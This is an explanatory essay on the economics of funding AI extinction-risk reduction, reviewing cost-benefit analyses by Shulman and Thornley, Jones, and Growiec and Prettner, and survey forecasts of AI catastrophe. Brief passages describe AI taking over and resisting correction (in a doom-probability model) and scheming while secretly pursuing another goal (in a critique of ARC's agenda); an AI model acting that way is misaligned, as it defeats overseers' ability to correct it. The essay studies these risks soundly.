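Shulman and Thornley also chose the threshold of 5 billion deaths. When a commenter asked why it was higher than usual, Thornley replied that the package passes with this threshold and that he was less sure it would pass with more common ones, such as 1 billion deaths. A catastrophe that kills 1 billion people gives each person only about a 1-in-9 chance of dying, so the package would have to prevent five times as many catastrophes of that size to save the same number of lives.

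### The AI share

Pandemic measures make up about 94% of the itemised cost, and Shulman and Thornley argue for them separately, without relying on imagined worlds. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. If the measures cut the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8%, they are worth $32 billion a year and cost about $30 billion. The pandemic spending could therefore pay for itself even if a pandemic that kills billions never comes.

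There is no such argument for the AI spending, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes. It has to be justified by its effect on the risk of an event that has never happened.

The AI spending is a small part of the package, at most $10 billion, or 3% of the itemised cost. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the 0.1-point cut in risk would come from it. On their cautious figures, the full cut is worth $517 billion to living Americans, so to be worth $10 billion, the AI spending must reduce the risk by 0.1 × 10 ÷ 517, or about 0.0019 percentage points. This is about a 1-in-52,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. With the $11.8 million value of a statistical life and the 3% discount rate, a chance of about 1 in 130,000 would be enough.

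Ord's 10% over a century comes to about 1% per decade, so the AI spending breaks even if it removes roughly 0.2% of the risk from AI. If the risk this decade is only 0.1%, the spending would have to remove about 2% of it. Neither reduction seems implausible for a billion dollars a year. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so the package would increase that spending at least tenfold. Their estimate may be out of date, though, and some of the new money might pay for research that AI companies would have done anyway.

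This analysis doesn't show whether a speculative alignment agenda is worth funding, because the $10 billion would pay for alignment research of every kind, interpretability research (which tries to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour) and work on AI policy. If $9.9 billion of mainstream research and policy work lowered the risk by 0.01 points, and the remaining $100 million went to speculative research that achieved nothing, the AI spending as a whole would still be worth about five times its cost.

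A high risk of catastrophe doesn't strengthen the case for a project that is unlikely to work either, because the project still has to lower that risk. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a stranger asks for your wallet in return for a minuscule chance of saving everyone from hell. He denies that this is Pascal's mugging because there is a 50% chance that everyone is going to hell, but that 50% chance is no reason to give him your wallet.

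### Average and marginal returns

Ord, whose estimates the calculation uses, raised several objections in comments on the version that Shulman and Thornley posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. He was sympathetic to the idea that concern for people alive today could justify substantial spending on existential risk, but he didn't think the numbers quite supported it.

Ord mainly worried that the package might be worth its total cost even though parts of it were not. The test applies to marginal returns, meaning what each further measure or billion dollars achieves. If the average return barely passes and returns vary widely, the least effective spending will fail. Ord thought that a government following the test would spend well under $400 billion.

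An example from elsewhere in Shulman and Thornley's chapter shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Safer research practices would halve the chance of an outbreak, and the Nucleic Acid Observatory would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Once one is in place, adding the other would cut it by 0.25 percentage points.

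Now suppose that each measure costs as much as a 0.3-point cut in risk is worth. Together they cut the risk by 0.75 points at a cost equivalent to 0.6 points, so the package passes a cost-benefit test. But the second measure adds only 0.25 points at a cost equivalent to 0.3, so the government would do better to stop after one. The second measure adds less because it overlaps with the first in the risk it removes. Martin and Pindyck found a similar result for a different reason, that paying to avert one disaster left people with less to spend on the next.

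Thornley accepted that a more detailed analysis would have to deal with this, but said the average was close to the bar only because he and Shulman had been so cautious. With more reasonable assumptions, he said, each measure would plausibly pass. Ord took this to mean that later versions should lead with the more realistic estimates. Thornley wrote a new paragraph on them, and the revised chapter includes the ratio of more than 20.

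That ratio gives a wider margin, since a measure would now have to be 20 times worse than average to fail. However, the largest part of the improvement comes from raising the guessed cut in risk from 0.1 to a more optimistic 0.5 percentage points. A package with a good average can also still include a measure that does nothing.

Suppose that the package reduces all three of Ord's risks by the same proportion, which would be about 5% on the cautious figures. AI accounts for more than half of the total risk, so the AI measures would be worth about $290 billion to living Americans and cost $10 billion. The pandemic measures would be worth about $85 billion and cost $300 billion, so they would pass a cost-benefit test only if we also counted the benefits of preventing smaller pandemics. But there is no particular reason to think that the package would work equally well on all three risks. The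 total reduction could still be 0.1 percentage points if the AI measures did nothing, so we can't tell from the total which of these cases is closer to the truth.

Ord also warned that cost-benefit analysts usually disapprove of basing a large funding decision on speculative estimates. He thought the package wouldn't be a high priority even if it narrowly passed. Thornley agreed that the speculation was a major problem, but wondered whether it would help to emphasise that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

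This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore a benefit because it is uncertain. It is weaker as a defence of the 0.1 points, because that estimate may be biased. People who recommend a programme are often more optimistic about it than others are. Analysts can compare traffic-safety predictions with the number of deaths that followed, but they can't do this for catastrophes that have never happened.

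Another commenter, who had worked in the British government, suggested that a project should return about three times what it costs, because government programmes have overheads and even good ones go wrong. On the cautious figures, the package falls short, with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 for all Americans and 1.3 for those alive today. To meet that standard, the AI spending would have to cut the risk by about 0.006 points instead of 0.0019.

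Smaller and poorer countries would find it harder to justify the package on their own. Ord pointed out that Britain has about a fifth of the American population and values each statistical life about a fifth as highly. The benefit to Britain would therefore be about a twenty-fifth of the American one, or some $26 billion from a package costing $400 billion. Thornley replied that countries could share the cost. Ord said that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, as a hopeful precedent. The United States had reason to make those cuts even if no other country joined, and more reason if others did. The same would be true of AI spending that is worthwhile for Americans alone.

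### Altruistic willingness to pay

Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to base their budgets on longtermism, partly because it could require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. But they think a cost-benefit test should include the concern many living people have for what happens after they die. They call the amount people would pay to uphold their moral commitments "altruistic willingness to pay."

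They take the idea from the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when something they care about morally is lost, even if the loss never affects them directly. American regulators have sometimes counted such losses. In its analysis of a rule on access for disabled people, the Department of Justice considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. It noted that the rule would be worth its cost even if non-users would pay only pennies on average. A federal appeals court also rejected the Interior Department's way of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

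If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year for that purpose. Shulman and Thornley would spend it mainly on refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. A refuge saves few of the people alive today, so it would do badly in a test that counts only their lives.

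The $5 figure is illustrative, and the evidence about what people would really pay is indirect. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley take this as a sign that longtermist arguments could win people over. It also suggests that answers to a survey of altruistic willingness to pay could vary widely depending on what researchers told people first. Respondents also didn't have to pay anything to express an opinion about extinction, as they would with a tax.

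A standard objection to counting altruism is that people who care about others also care about what others have to pay. If we count people's concern for their neighbours' benefits but not for their neighbours' costs, we will spend too much, and if we count both, they cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for the refuges we build, so they bear no cost that would offset their benefit. They also argue against leaving such causes to charity, because some people will contribute only if they know that others will too, and a government can guarantee this in a way that a charity can't.

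Valuing the future by what living people are willing to pay for it keeps it from outweighing everything else. At five dollars each, the total is $1.65 billion a year whether we expect 100 trillion future people or 10²⁴. Someone who promises ever larger numbers of future lives gets no more money unless living people want to pay more.

Unlike refuges, alignment research could also save most of the people alive today, so any altruistic payment would come on top of what they would pay for their own safety. About $3 a year from each American would cover the whole AI part of the package. But the altruistic payment is for reducing the risk to future generations, so how much people would offer for a speculative agenda should depend on how much they think it would reduce that risk.

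## Economic models of how much to spend on reducing AI extinction risk

Shulman and Thornley asked whether a package of measures was worth its price. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asked how much a country should spend before another dollar is no longer worth it. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considered, even if nobody cares about future generations. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year. But his calculation mixes up years and decades, and correcting this changes the answer a lot.

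### The trade-off between consumption and survival

Jones imagines an average American who lives through a dangerous period of ten years. During that time she divides her income between consumption, *c*, and spending on safety, *x*. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and if it doesn't she lives out the rest of her life and spends nothing more on safety. She chooses *x* to maximise

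*u*(*c*) + [1 − δ(*x*)] × β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is how much she benefits from her consumption during the dangerous period, δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction if she spends *x*, and *V* is what the rest of her life is worth to her. The factor β discounts *V* because it comes later. Jones estimates *V* from the official value of a statistical life, so *V* covers only people who are already alive. He also assumes that AI will arrive whatever she does.

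The chance of extinction depends on spending in this way:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable risk, so each reduces risk slightly less than the one before. To choose α, Jones asks what fraction of the avoidable risk, ξ, would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety.

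The best level of spending satisfies the first-order condition

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

The left side is what she loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is what she gains by spending that dollar on safety, which is the resulting fall in the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the rest of her life. If the right side is larger, she should spend more. Parson's rule for asteroid spending uses the same logic.

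Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the ten years, half of it avoidable, and supposes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value to $7.5 million. After discounting at 1% a year, this is about 122 times average annual consumption.

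With these inputs, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It is 8.3% if the risk is half as large and 23.2% if twice as large. He also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. The risk varied from 0 to 2%, the avoidable share from 0 to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the dangerous period from 5 to 20 years. The fraction of avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove varied from 0 to 99%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

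Jones compares these results to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans cut back economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, reducing GDP by nearly 4%. He suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile to reduce the risk from AI if AI is at least that dangerous. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it would kill 0.44% of people.

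The comparison with the pandemic makes large sums seem less outlandish, but it isn't strong evidence for spending them. Jones sees little reason to think 4% of GDP was the right amount, and he notes that the pandemic was short. Spending 1% of GDP every year for a decade would cost more than twice as much as a single loss of 4%. People who stayed home could also be fairly confident that they were lowering their chance of infection, whereas nobody knows how much a dollar of AI safety research lowers the chance of extinction.

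### Correcting the time units

Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output. Jones treats consumption and output as equal, and on his figures, removing all of the avoidable risk is worth 0.5% of 122 years of consumption, or about 0.6 years. The spending removes only two-thirds of that risk, so the average American gives up 1.6 years of output for a benefit worth 0.4 years.

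The error comes from measuring the cost and the benefit in different units. Jones measures spending in decades of output, so a year's GDP counts as 0.1. But he measures the value of a life in years of consumption, which gives 122 instead of the 12.2 it would be in decades. This makes survival look ten times as valuable as it should.

We can redo the baseline calculation by working out the return on the first dollar. If spending a year's GDP removes half of the avoidable risk, the first dollars remove it at a rate of ln 2, or 69%, per year of GDP. The avoidable risk is 0.5% and survival is worth 122 years of consumption, so the first dollar spent on safety returns 0.69 × 0.005 × 122, or about 42 cents. Later dollars return even less, so the best level of spending at baseline is zero, not 15.8% of GDP.

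The table shows how the result depends on the risk, with Jones's other inputs unchanged.

| Risk over ten years | Return on the first dollar | Best yearly spending, as published | Best yearly spending, in matching units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.21 | 8.3% of GDP | zero |
| 1% | $0.42 | 15.8% | zero |
| 2% | $0.85 | 23.2% | zero |
| 5% | $2.12 | not given | 8.3% |
| 10% | $4.23 | not given | 15.8% |
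| 20% | $8.46 | not given | 23.2% |

The shares Jones published are right for risks ten times as large as the ones he matched them with. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%. Many AI researchers would put the risk higher. In the survey Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although the questions weren't about the next ten years.

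With the correction, the best level of spending also falls to zero in every variation Jones tried that counts only people alive today. Spending comes closest to being worthwhile if a year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk, in which case the first dollar returns 98 cents. The best level of spending would be zero in roughly 85% of his simulations, instead of a third. If the risk could be as high as 10%, that share would be about half.

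In one variation, Jones adds future people equal in number to those alive today and values each of their lives twice as highly. The published result is spending of 29.5% of GDP, which falls to about 4.9% when the units match. This is the only variation he lists in which spending stays above zero after the correction. So at a risk of 1%, even modest concern for future generations can decide whether any spending is justified, which is the opposite of what Jones set out to show.

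The result is also somewhat more favourable because he equates consumption with GDP. GDP per person is about $85,000, not $56,000. If a year's GDP means the country's actual output, the first dollar returns only 28 cents at baseline.

Jones has continued to report the original results. His August 2025 slides use the same units, and the abstract of the published chapter repeats that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. In an interview with Stanford's business school, reported by Gilson (2026), he again gave an average of just over 8% and said that the best amount was zero in about a third of simulations.

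Another of Jones's calculations holds up better. He reasons that an American who values her life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over 20 years, that is between 5% and 6% of GDP per person each year. This figure is correct as the most she would pay to remove the whole 1% risk, but a sensible level of spending also depends on how much of the risk the spending would remove.

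Jones also makes a rough estimate by assuming that each 1% increase in spending cuts the risk by at least 0.01%. With a 1% risk and a life valued at $10 million, the best level of spending is then 0.01 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $1,000 per person. He equates this to 1.8% of income, but the $1,000 has to cover the whole dangerous period. If that period lasts ten years, the spending is $100 per person a year, or about $34 billion a year for the United States.

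Spending $34 billion would be far more than anyone spends now. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 *New York Times* column, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in the previous year. Spending has probably grown since, but it would have to grow enormously to match. So one of Jones's formulas supports a huge increase even at a 1% risk, while the other supports no spending.

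The models give different answers because they use different assumptions about how much the first dollars reduce the risk. If a 1% increase in spending always cuts the risk by the same percentage, the first few dollars are extraordinarily effective, since doubling a tiny budget costs almost nothing. In Jones's main model, the first dollar reduces the risk only slightly more than the billionth. No data support either assumption.

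### When the best amount is zero

Jones gives a general condition for spending nothing. In matching units, it is

−ln(1 − ξ) × φδ₀ × *L* < 1

where *L* is the value of survival in years of consumption, about 122 at baseline. The first term is how effective spending is at the start, and the second is the risk that money could remove. If the product of all three is below 1, the first dollar returns less than a dollar, and so does every dollar after it.

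As Parson pointed out, a high risk isn't enough to justify spending. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% and half of it is avoidable in principle, but spending a year's GDP on the available research would remove only 0.1% of the avoidable part. The first dollar would return about 3 cents. Nearly everyone in this example has good reason to fear extinction, but they would still do better to keep their money or spend it on something other than this research.

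In Jones's simulations too, the best amount was zero when the risk was low or the means of reducing it were poor.

The condition assumes that returns fall from the first dollar onwards, but research often doesn't work like that. A team might need several years of salaries before it can prove anything useful, so the first million dollars could achieve nothing while the first 10 million achieve a great deal. For such a project, a funder should compare the total cost with the total expected benefit rather than look only at the return on the first dollar.

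### What the model leaves out

In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned Jones's guess about how much safety spending would reduce the risk. He also doubted that we can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too. If a safety measure delays useful AI by a year, people lose whatever they would have gained from it in that year, and research budgets don't include that loss.

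Lashkari also asked whether human extinction is just the death of every individual. Jones has to assume that it is, since he values survival one life at a time. Judith Chevalier, who commented on Jones's chapter, considered whether people care less about extinction than the summed value of individual lives suggests.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looked at asteroid defence to see what governments will pay in practice to reduce extinction risk. By her generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on it since 2015, including a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path. She guesses that this has halved the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, that works out to about $750,000 per expected life saved, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million.

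If the protection lasts longer than ten years, the government pays even less per life. Yet asteroid defence is popular. In a 2023 survey Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA shouldn't do it.

This shows what governments have been willing to spend, which may be very different from what they should spend. A government could underinvest in preventing something that has never happened to its voters. Chevalier suggests that the public may find such small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may be leaving the cost to others. Deflecting an asteroid protects every country, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. The incentive to wait could be stronger with AI, because a country that neglects safety might also get richer sooner.

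### How much risk a social planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach even stronger conclusions than Jones. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad.) They ask how much risk a benevolent planner, choosing on behalf of humanity, would accept in return for faster economic growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove the risk.

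One model calculates the probability of doom from four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are misaligned from the start, and that it resists correction if its goals go wrong later. Doom requires the first two and at least one of the last two, so if each probability is 50%, the probability of doom is about 19%. Alignment research mainly affects the last two. In this example, lowering the chance of initial misalignment by one percentage point lowers the probability of doom by only an eighth of a point, because in most cases AI never arrives, never takes over, or goes wrong later anyway.

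In their baseline case, AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but might kill everyone immediately. A planner who discounts the future at 3% a year would accept this gamble only if the risk were below 0.28%. (One passage of the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.)

The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In their baseline, Growiec and Prettner assume that the benefits of consumption level off, so that even unlimited wealth would make people only slightly better off than they are now. If the planner instead has logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to 45%. If consumption loses its value faster than in the baseline, the acceptable risk falls to about 0.001%.

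Growiec and Prettner use logarithmic utility to estimate how much the planner would pay. They consider a 1% chance of immediate extinction, followed by a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years if people survive the first danger. For every growth rate and discount rate they try, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 25%. Under their formula, the planner would give up at least about 11% to remove the immediate 1% risk alone.

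These amounts are so large partly because the model assigns a very high value to being alive. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, the minimum would be about $1.20 a year. In their baseline, this makes one year of life worth around 430 years of consumption, compared with about 4.5 years for Jones.

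If we keep the rest of their baseline but use Jones's value for a year of life, the planner would accept a risk of about 20% instead of 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the least the planner would pay to remove an immediate 1% risk falls from 11% of consumption a year to about 5%, which is still a great deal of money. But the claim that almost no risk is acceptable depends on a value of life far above the one governments use.

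The planner also counts people who haven't been born, because Growiec and Prettner add up wellbeing from now until the end of time. Discounting gives later generations less weight, but at a rate of 3%, about 30% of the weight still goes to the period more than 40 years from now. At 0.2%, the lowest rate they try, the share is 92%. Their results therefore can't show that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify the spending, as Jones's are meant to.

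Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in alignment research. They show that removing the risk could be worth a lot, but the planner in their model buys complete safety. They don't estimate how much safety a dollar of research buys, so we can't tell how much of the money should go to research.

### Applying the models to one project

We could try applying Jones's model to the foundation's $10 million, which is roughly 1 part in 3 million of American GDP (about $31 trillion). At his baseline effectiveness, spending this much lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 900 million.

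By his rough estimate, if the world goes on spending about $100 million a year on AI safety for ten years, an extra $10 million raises the total by 1% and cuts a 1% risk by 0.01% of its size. That is an absolute reduction of 1 in a million, which makes the same research look about 900 times as effective as before.

Shulman and Thornley's analysis shows the same problem on a larger scale. On their cautious figures, the $10 billion of spending on AI risk would need at least a 1-in-52,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe to be worth its cost. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, that much spending would have about a 1-in-900,000 chance, so it would have to be roughly 17 times as effective as he assumes. Neither paper has evidence to settle which is closer to the truth.

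Models like these are better suited to judging whether a whole country spends too little than to choosing which research to fund. If the risk this decade is 5% and money reduces it as easily as Jones assumes, present spending is far too low, and a government can conclude that without knowing which project will succeed. But a foundation choosing between agendas can't use the same average for all of them, because it would get the same answer for a team with a promising route to aligning advanced AI as for a team with no useful ideas.

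## Estimating how much risk a long-shot research agenda removes

To judge a project, the foundation has to work out what would need to happen for its 10 million dollars to save anyone. The earlier example, in which a project lowered the risk by 1 in 100,000, had three steps: a catastrophe is coming, the research produces a working method, and the method prevents the catastrophe. The last step combines several separate uncertainties, so it helps to divide the process into six steps instead. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of a million imaginary worlds like ours get through each step.

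| Link | What has to be true | Chance | Worlds remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI would kill most or all people without this research | 5% | 50,000 |
| Success | The agenda produces a method that works on the systems that would cause the catastrophe | 1% | 500 |
| Timing | The method is ready before those systems are | 30% | 150 |
| Adoption | The developers of those systems use it | 40% | 60 |
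| No substitute | Nobody else would have found an equivalent in time | 50% | 30 |
| Share of risk removed | The method prevents the catastrophe, and no other cause brings it about anyway | 20% | 6 |

The project saves 6 worlds in a million, so the absolute risk reduction is 0.0006 percentage points.

Each chance in the table is a share of the worlds in the row above, not of all worlds. People easily forget this because they tend to estimate each chance separately. The worlds where AI causes a catastrophe are probably the ones where alignment is hard, AI arrives early and companies are careless. In those worlds the agenda is less likely to succeed or finish in time, and companies are less likely to be willing to use it.

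Suppose alignment is easy in half of all possible worlds and hard in the other half. In the easy worlds, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the agenda has a 20% chance of success. In the hard worlds, the risk is 18% and the chance of success is 2%. Multiplying the average risk (10%) by the average chance of success (11%) gives an estimated risk reduction of 1.1 percentage points. Calculating the reduction separately for each kind of world and then averaging gives 0.38 points, about a third as much, because the agenda is more likely to succeed where the risk is already low.

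Multiplying probabilities carelessly can also make a project look worse than it is. If AI advances slowly, a result is more likely to arrive in time, and companies also have longer to adopt it. If slow and fast progress are equally likely, and the chances of timely arrival and of adoption are each 80% under slow progress and 10% under fast, the chance of both is 32.5%, whereas multiplying the two averages of 45% gives about 20%.

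A sceptic can make almost any project look unlikely to succeed by adding more steps to the estimate and giving each a modest probability. This is fair only if the sceptic estimates each probability assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, a company is much more likely to adopt a method that demonstrably works than a typical idea from a research paper.

The chain leaves out indirect effects too. People trained on a failed agenda might later do something useful. But the research could also make things worse if a method that looks sound but isn't leads a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

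### How likely is a catastrophe without the research?

Nearly all the public argument is about the first link. The most quoted numbers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers with papers in leading AI venues. About half of them estimated the probability that AI will ever cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

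Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose answers varied far less. The median was 10%, and 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks they were probably repeating what people had written, including published surveys. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence about the risk, though people who ask a chatbot may conclude that experts agree.

The researchers answered in 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI. Critics also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 15% of the people contacted took part, which is respectable for a survey of this kind. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*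 (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Even if that holds generally, it could be because learning about the subject makes people worry or because worried people learn about it.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked narrower questions in a months-long tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of answers between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them answered 1% or less.

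The newest forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from a survey in May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They answered once assuming slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, where it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work.

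| Respondents | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | 2050 / 2100 | 5% / 10% |

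These numbers measure different things, and none can be used directly in a calculation about 8 billion lives. Disempowerment might leave everyone alive. A catastrophe that only just meets the 2026 threshold kills about 800 million people, a tenth as many as extinction, so preventing it is worth about a tenth as much. The Delphi study described in *New paper: Prioritizing risks from AI*, in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, used "catastrophic" even more broadly, to include any event that costs more than $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a better than 10% chance of reaching that level within five years.

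The deadline also matters if we count only people alive today. In both 2026 scenarios, half of this century's risk comes after 2050, when many of those people will have died of other causes.

### Can anyone know these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers at all. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles human extinction by AI closely enough to support a similar estimate. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids that have never hit us, because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters therefore have to use personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor found the written reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament much like anyone else's speculation.

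Narayanan and Kapoor show why checking past predictions, the usual way to decide whose judgement to trust, fails for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first score better, or about a trillion under another common scoring rule.

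The tournament's results support them on this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and specialists had given 24.6%. The specialists' better forecasts here give little reason to trust their higher estimates of risk, because predicting that AI will be good at mathematics is very different from predicting that it will kill people. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

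In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends putting numbers on the risk. She argues that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, only a vaguer one. Numbers also let us see how opinion changes with the news. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. It began on 24 February. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends scoring forecasts on nearer-term AI questions, because nobody can build up a track record on the arrival of human-level AI itself.

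The invasion is a favourable example for Hickman, since people have seen many wars and this question was answered within weeks. Still, she is right that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guess. A government that spends nothing on alignment is betting that the risk is low or that research won't reduce it. As Thornley noted about his own estimate, a speculative figure can be too low as easily as too high. But Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these figures are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

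They also limit their argument to public policy, where officials must justify coercion and spending to people who disagree. They accept that such forecasts may help private decision-makers, so a foundation can use them, but relying on a single number would be unwise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later exercise in which a group of worried experts put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A range from 0.4%, roughly the superforecasters' median for extinction, to the worried group's 20% covers most serious opinion.

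### Success, timing and adoption

Nobody surveys the chance that a particular agenda succeeds, and the people who know it best disagree. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic describes problems with the Alignment Research Center's work on explaining neural networks. One worry is that the method has to explain any scheming by a system (behaving well while secretly pursuing another goal) without spending effort on everything else that doesn't affect its performance, and the critic didn't see how to do this. Someone who had since returned to the centre replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer and bolder answers, but doubted that the critic would find them comforting.

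A funder could reasonably run the calculation with any chance of such an agenda succeeding from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. These are values to test, not estimates. A funder would need an argument to go much higher or much lower. For a much lower chance, that argument might be that the central problem is impossible.

Whether a theory is ready in time depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of its panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning an affordable system that outperforms nearly all professionals at office work. If this happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so a theory that takes until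 then would seem to have an 80% chance of being ready first.

That 80% is too high for the chain, because AI has probably arrived sooner than average if it causes a catastrophe that kills people alive today. The panel may also expect AI to arrive later than it will. In April and May, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

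At least one programme seems to have run into this problem already. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, began its Safeguarded AI programme hoping to use mathematical specifications and proofs to make advanced AI safe enough for critical uses. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, ARIA changed course in November 2025 because AI was advancing faster than the programme's timetable allowed. It dropped the second phase of one part and added work on formally verified firewalls. Ammann also writes in version 2.0 of *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, that the programme's thinking has evolved since early 2024. Some of the work may still prove useful, but a 2024 estimate of the original plan's chance of finishing in time would probably have been too high.

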